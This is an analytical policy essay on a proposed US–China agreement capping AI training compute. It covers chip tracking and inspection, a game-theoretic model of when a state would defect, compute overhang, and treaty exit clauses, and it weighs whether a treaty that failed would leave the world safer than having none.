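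Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would limit the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers could freely train models with up to 10²² operations, would need approval and monitoring above that, and could not exceed 10²⁴. The ceiling is low because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model. Some models available in 2025 had already exceeded it, including the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

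To check compliance, governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and inspect large groups of chips. No one could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, powerful chips made by Nvidia, outside a monitored site. The table shows why that cap matters, assuming each chip performs 500 trillion useful operations a second. The last row uses the threshold above which a California law treats a model as "frontier".

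| Size of training run | Rule in the proposal | Time needed with 16 chips | Time needed with 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² operations | Approval and monitoring begin | 2 weeks | 33 minutes |
| 10²⁴ operations | Ban begins | 4 years | 2.3 days |
| 10²⁶ operations | Banned | About 400 years | 7.6 months |

A group that obeyed the cap could do little harm by training alone. But a hidden site with 10,000 chips could exceed the main limit over a weekend, so inspectors would have to find the site before the training started.

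The ban would also cover research into better training methods, because these let developers get more from the same chips. Inspectors would enforce this through interviews and whistleblowers. Research is much easier to hide than a data centre, and a permitted experiment may look very similar to a forbidden one, as it did in Soviet germ laboratories.

The United States and China would lead an executive council and try to bring in every other country. If a country refused or cheated, the members could use sanctions, visa bans and controls on chip exports, and could "disrupt" its work on superintelligence if necessary. Disruption might mean a cyberattack if the target were a small country, but it could start a war if the target were China or the United States. Dean Acheson saw the same difficulty in the punishment clause of the Baruch Plan.

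Scher and colleagues accept that the plan would give up the American lead in AI, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and cost industry a lot of money. They also accept that governments do not yet want such an agreement, and they describe a series of smaller steps towards it. Any agreement that governments sign in the next few years would therefore probably be weaker than the plan.

### The case for an imperfect treaty

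The main attraction of even a leaky treaty is that it buys time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If China paused too, but nobody else did, the next developer would take perhaps a couple of years to catch up. On these estimates, a two-country treaty that failed to restrain other countries would still buy more time than one country pausing alone, though the value of that time would depend on how researchers used it.

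A treaty would also make officials deal with each other regularly. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that support from leaders "produces a channel rather than a process" unless both countries have agencies that can evaluate models and set thresholds. A treaty with inspections would force them to build such agencies. The September agreement may already do a little of this. Wang Zichen of a Beijing think tank said that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make relations more durable (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Associated Press, republished by ABC News, 2026).

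Verification takes practice as well. In *Part III* of a series on AI chips that can prove how they have been used, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe what rivals would need to do before trusting such chips. The rivals could design the security parts together and justify every choice to each other. If they trusted each other too little for that, each side could supply its own security processor, and the chip would shut down whenever the two processors disagreed. Independent laboratories would then test random samples from the factory.

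Aarne and Petrie think governments could set up a basic version fairly quickly but would need longer to reach high confidence, which is a good reason to start before anyone agrees on the limits. A treaty that only counted chips would restrict nobody, so it would fail if its aim were to prevent superintelligence, but it would leave a chip registry and trained inspectors for a later treaty to use. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument from Chatham House, a British think tank, that serious global coordination will become feasible only after an AI crisis that crosses borders, and only where governments can build on existing institutions. If that is right, a weak treaty could be most useful after it has failed, when governments responding to a crisis could build on its registry and inspectors.

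However, governments can spend years arguing about the details of inspection and lose the larger agreement. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins a set of warnings about AI with the talks of early 1963 on banning all nuclear tests, in which the Americans wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviets offered three. They dropped underground tests from the ban that summer, partly because they could check the rest without inspectors. Data centres can be seen from space, so an AI treaty could rely partly on outside observation, but satellites cannot show what the chips are calculating.

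### The case against one

In January 2025 the policy writers McBride and Thierer argued that rivals would use American restraint to catch up. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent made a related point after he returned from Shenzhen. He said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. A short lead makes this problem of one-sided restraint more serious.

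Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States stopped with that lead and China secretly carried on at full speed, China would draw level after seven months and be five months ahead after a year. But a project that has to hide its chips, electricity and staff would probably be slower. At a third of the speed, it would need 21 months to draw level, and if inspectors found it after a year, the United States would still be three months ahead.

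The speed of a hidden project would depend largely on its access to chips. Bessent said that China was ordering few of the better American chips it could still buy under licence, and that its own chipmakers were "probably many years behind". If so, China would struggle to run a large secret project and a convincing legal industry at the same time. That constraint could disappear if the United States relaxed its chip controls in return for China's signature. China would then have more chips when the treaty collapsed than it would have had without one. A failed treaty that left the export controls in place would carry much less of this risk.

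The argument also assumes that an American lead makes the world safer. That is plausible if the danger comes from what a hostile government would do with AI. If the danger is that nobody can control the system, how careful the developer is matters more than which country it is in. Opponents could reply that a leader with a few months to spare has time for some extra testing, but this helps only if the leader is willing to use up its lead that way.

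According to Schwab and colleagues, the analyst Anton Leicht thinks international agreements cannot bind Washington either, because it treats control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. If each government expected the other to ignore the treaty, the treaty would change little and so do little direct harm. It would be more dangerous if only one government believed in the treaty.

### How compliance could weaken inside China

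A Chinese breach might begin with local officials and companies, even if the central government had signed in good faith. Local governments compete for investment, and officials who have helped to pay for a data centre have little reason to report that it is running a banned training job. A company could describe training as the ordinary use of an existing model, report fewer chips than it has, or rent computing power abroad through a subsidiary. Ministries in Beijing might see only the paperwork, and they might prefer not to look further if the work was helping China catch up.

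Something similar happened under the Montreal Protocol. China had agreed to stop making and using the gas CFC-11, but from about 2013 factories in eastern China used it illegally to make insulating foam. In 2018 scientists reported that the amount in the atmosphere was falling more slowly than expected. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had dropped sharply.

The central government did enforce the treaty once the evidence was public. But that evidence took about five years to appear, even though it came from air samples that any country could take. Five years would be far too slow for AI, and a data centre emits nothing that would reveal a banned training run as clearly. Inspectors would need to visit the sites or use chips that record their computations, instead of relying on reports from Beijing.

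American companies would have similar reasons to cheat, and a state government that depends on a data centre for tax revenue might not look closely either. But employees, journalists and courts are freer to expose a breach in the United States than in China, so the same treaty could restrain American companies more than Chinese ones even if both governments intended to comply.

### When one breach is enough

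Most of the treaties that did some good while failing dealt with harms that add up. If one country ignores a limit on sulphur, its neighbours' cuts still leave the air cleaner. A ban on superintelligence would aim to prevent even one uncontrollable system, because one might be as bad as several. Suppose a treaty stopped each of ten hidden projects from building such a system within a decade with 95 per cent reliability. The chance that at least one project would succeed is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

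This makes an AI treaty more likely to fail, but the failure would not necessarily be worse than no treaty. If open competition would have produced such a system within the decade, the treaty has reduced the chance from near certainty to 40 per cent. A breach is worse than no treaty only if it brings the danger sooner, or if the people who break the treaty are more reckless than those who would otherwise have built the system first. The second possibility is serious because the treaty would remove the careful developers from the race and leave the ones willing to cheat.

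Even very good inspections can miss a small breach. In an example from Aarne and Petrie, inspectors thoroughly test one chip in every thousand. If a cheat slips 1,000 altered chips into the supply, the inspectors have about a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one. Sampling would therefore be a fair defence against secretly training a new model, which would take many altered chips. But a thief might need only one altered chip to copy a powerful model out of a protected system, and inspectors would have a one in a thousand chance of testing it.

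### When it would pay to defect

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when a country would secretly abandon a treaty. Two rivals each receive a value of 1 as long as both cooperate. If one defects and the other finds out, both race. Let W be the value of winning the race, d the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both, and q the first defector's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. Losing is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. Neither side gains by defecting if

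W × (1 − d) × q < 1

In the example, where W is 1.5 and d is 10 per cent, defection is worthwhile only if the first defector has more than a 74 per cent chance of winning. Quick detection keeps that chance close to 50 per cent, because the other side can respond before it falls far behind. The 74 per cent threshold changes a good deal with the assumptions.

| Value of winning | Chance of catastrophe in a race | Defection pays if the chance of winning is above |
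|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 35% | Never |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |

In general, a government never gains by defecting if d is greater than 1 − 1/W. (Aarne and Petrie print the condition as d greater than 1/W, which gives the same threshold only when W is 2.) A treaty is therefore most stable when both governments fear a race. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated and that winning would let it dominate the world has a strong reason to cheat.

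The model probably makes treaties look a little too safe. As Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, a government would rather lose to a human rival than see an AI system destroy everyone. If losing were worth 0.4 instead of 0, gambling on victory would be more attractive, and the threshold in their main example would fall from 74 to about 65 per cent.

The same calculation applies to joining. On the main example's figures, a country with an 80 per cent chance of winning an open race would refuse the treaty, because racing is worth 0.8 × 1.5 × 0.9, or 1.08. It would join if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17 per cent, or if its rival offered enough in return. The simplest explanation for the difference between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen may be that the country that is ahead has more to lose from a limit. But Chinese companies may have their own reasons to want some rules. *The AI arms race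 has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) suggests that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern.

How a treaty controls chips affects how it would fail. Under a treaty that relies only on inspections, members keep chips that they could use for anything, and inspectors report what they see. A defector gains only a small lead, but once the treaty collapses, everyone can start dangerous training immediately, which could set off a race among equals. Under a treaty that builds its rules into the chips, a defector must first find a way around them. If it finds one that works on thousands of chips, it could gain a very large lead while its rivals' chips remain locked. Negotiators would have to choose which of these risks to accept.

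### The overhang

Aarne and Petrie call the unused capacity under a verification-only treaty a "compute overhang". The overhang could be bigger for AI than it was for nuclear weapons under New START, because both better algorithms and more chips would add to it. Finke points out that a cap on computation would not pause AI, because developers would keep finding better methods and data.

Suppose that during a treaty the stock of chips grows by 50 per cent a year, because companies need them for permitted uses, and that better methods double what each chip can achieve every year. Developers' effective capacity then triples each year. If the treaty collapses after four years, they could train a model with 81 times the effective computation available at the start.

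Without a treaty, companies would have reached the same capacity in four steps, a year apart, each tripling their capacity. After each step they could have seen what the new model did and fixed some of its faults. If the treaty collapsed, they could take all four steps within a few months. Like stored warheads, the overhang is dangerous mainly because it could be used quickly.

A treaty that restricted more would lead to a smaller increase if it failed. If it froze the stock of chips but did not limit research, the increase after four years would be 16-fold. If it also slowed improvements in methods to 20 per cent a year, the increase would be only about twofold. This is one reason Scher and colleagues want limits on research, even though they are difficult to check. A compromise text that kept the cap on training but dropped the limits on chips and research could therefore fail more dangerously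 than the full proposal.

### How an AI treaty should end

An AI treaty could avoid a sudden release if it ended gradually. Finke examined how earlier treaties provided for their own endings and found that none included a test of success that would end the whole treaty. They mainly specified what a dissatisfied state must do to leave. The lack of a success test would matter more for AI, because most people who want limits on the technology also want to use it eventually.

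Finke recommends a five-year treaty. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit on computation. These conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. Finke would prefer to raise the limit in steps. Raising it tenfold each year, for example, would bring it from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ operations in two years and give developers time to study each generation of models.

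A fixed end date is a weakness here too, because companies that expect no renewal could buy chips and plan training runs in advance, and could lobby governments to let the treaty lapse. Finke suggests that the limits may have to cover such preparations. Harstad proposes that climate treaties keep strict limits in force until the members agree to change them. Applied to AI, this would give companies less reason to prepare for a particular date. But governments whose view of AI may change quickly would hesitate to join a treaty with no end date, and a government that felt trapped might cheat.

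For that reason, Finke would let a member withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke imagines that a country outside the treaty has acquired enough chips to match the leading members and is starting to build a data centre to house the chips. The fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. In a sample of 86 international agreements, 28 per cent had notice periods of four months or less.

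Four months' notice is long enough for an AI company to get a lot done but leaves diplomats little time to negotiate. Members that already had data centres would not need to build anything, and on the assumptions in the table of training times, 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 23 days. A notice of withdrawal could therefore start a race among the remaining members before anyone had tried to settle the dispute. Japan gave two years' notice in 1934, which left its rivals far more time.

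Finke includes the right to withdraw only because a country outside the treaty might catch up, and would omit it if every country able to build advanced AI had joined. Omitting it seems sensible if inspections are reliable. If they aren't, having a right to withdraw may be safer, because other members at least learn that a country is leaving.

### What four years of delay could be worth

Suppose a treaty delays a dangerous system by four years and then collapses. If each extra year of safety work cuts the risk of disaster by three percentage points, the delay cuts it by 12. The collapse then starts a hurried race, which adds some risk, and less careful developers may have moved into the lead, which would add more. The failed treaty is better than none only if these two increases total less than 12 points.

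The figures in the table are invented, but they show which assumptions matter. A negative result means the failed treaty left the world safer than no treaty would have.

| Assumptions | Reduction from delay | Added by the race | Added by less careful developers | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay works and the race is moderate | 12 | 4 | 2 | −6 |
| The overhang makes the race much worse | 12 | 9 | 2 | −1 |
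| Cheats also take the lead | 12 | 9 | 6 | +3 |
| Safety work achieves only one point a year | 4 | 4 | 2 | +2 |
| A secret project cuts the delay to one year | 3 | 4 | 2 | +3 |
| Chip tracking survives and slows the race | 12 | 2 | 1 | −9 |

Opponents of a treaty first dispute how much it would delay dangerous AI. If China kept working in secret, a dangerous system might arrive only slightly later than it would have without the treaty, and from a developer nobody was watching. Opponents can also doubt that safety work would go well during a pause, since researchers learn about the faults of powerful models partly by studying those models. Companies might also spend less on safety if they could not sell the systems that needed it.

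Supporters reply that the race would be hurried without a treaty too, so only the extra hurry counts against the treaty. That could be small if companies are already racing as fast as they can. Supporters also expect some of the systems set up under the treaty to remain after it fails. Governments that knew where most of the chips were could agree on a new limit more quickly, or at least detect a secret project sooner.

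The two sides also often start from different estimates of the risk. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers cited by Aarne and Petrie, the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 per cent or more. Someone who puts the total risk at 5 per cent can expect a delay to remove at most 5 percentage points, rather than the 12 in the illustration, so a much milder race would be enough to make the failed treaty worse than none. Such a person may also care more about the new medicines and economic growth lost to the delay, which the illustration leaves out.

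People who think disaster is very likely may also think that a few years would do little to prevent it. Scher and colleagues expect that making superintelligence safe could take decades. If the problem needs thirty years of work, the first four may reduce the risk by much less than 12 points. A treaty that collapsed after four years would then mostly have postponed the disaster, though four more years would still be worth a great deal to everyone alive. A short delay is most valuable to people who think the problem is serious and that a few years could make a real difference to it.

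Both sides could accept some kinds of agreement despite these disputes. An incident channel or a shared chip registry would restrain neither country and create no overhang, so its failure could do little harm beyond false reassurance. The failure of a training cap without reliable inspections could do much more harm, because the cap would slow honest developers, let chips and methods accumulate, and provide no early warning of a breach. Such a treaty, if it failed, would probably be worse than no treaty. A cap with close inspections and a gradual ending seems more likely to leave some benefit if it fails, but it would be the hardest of the three to negotiate, and neither Trump nor Xi has proposed one.
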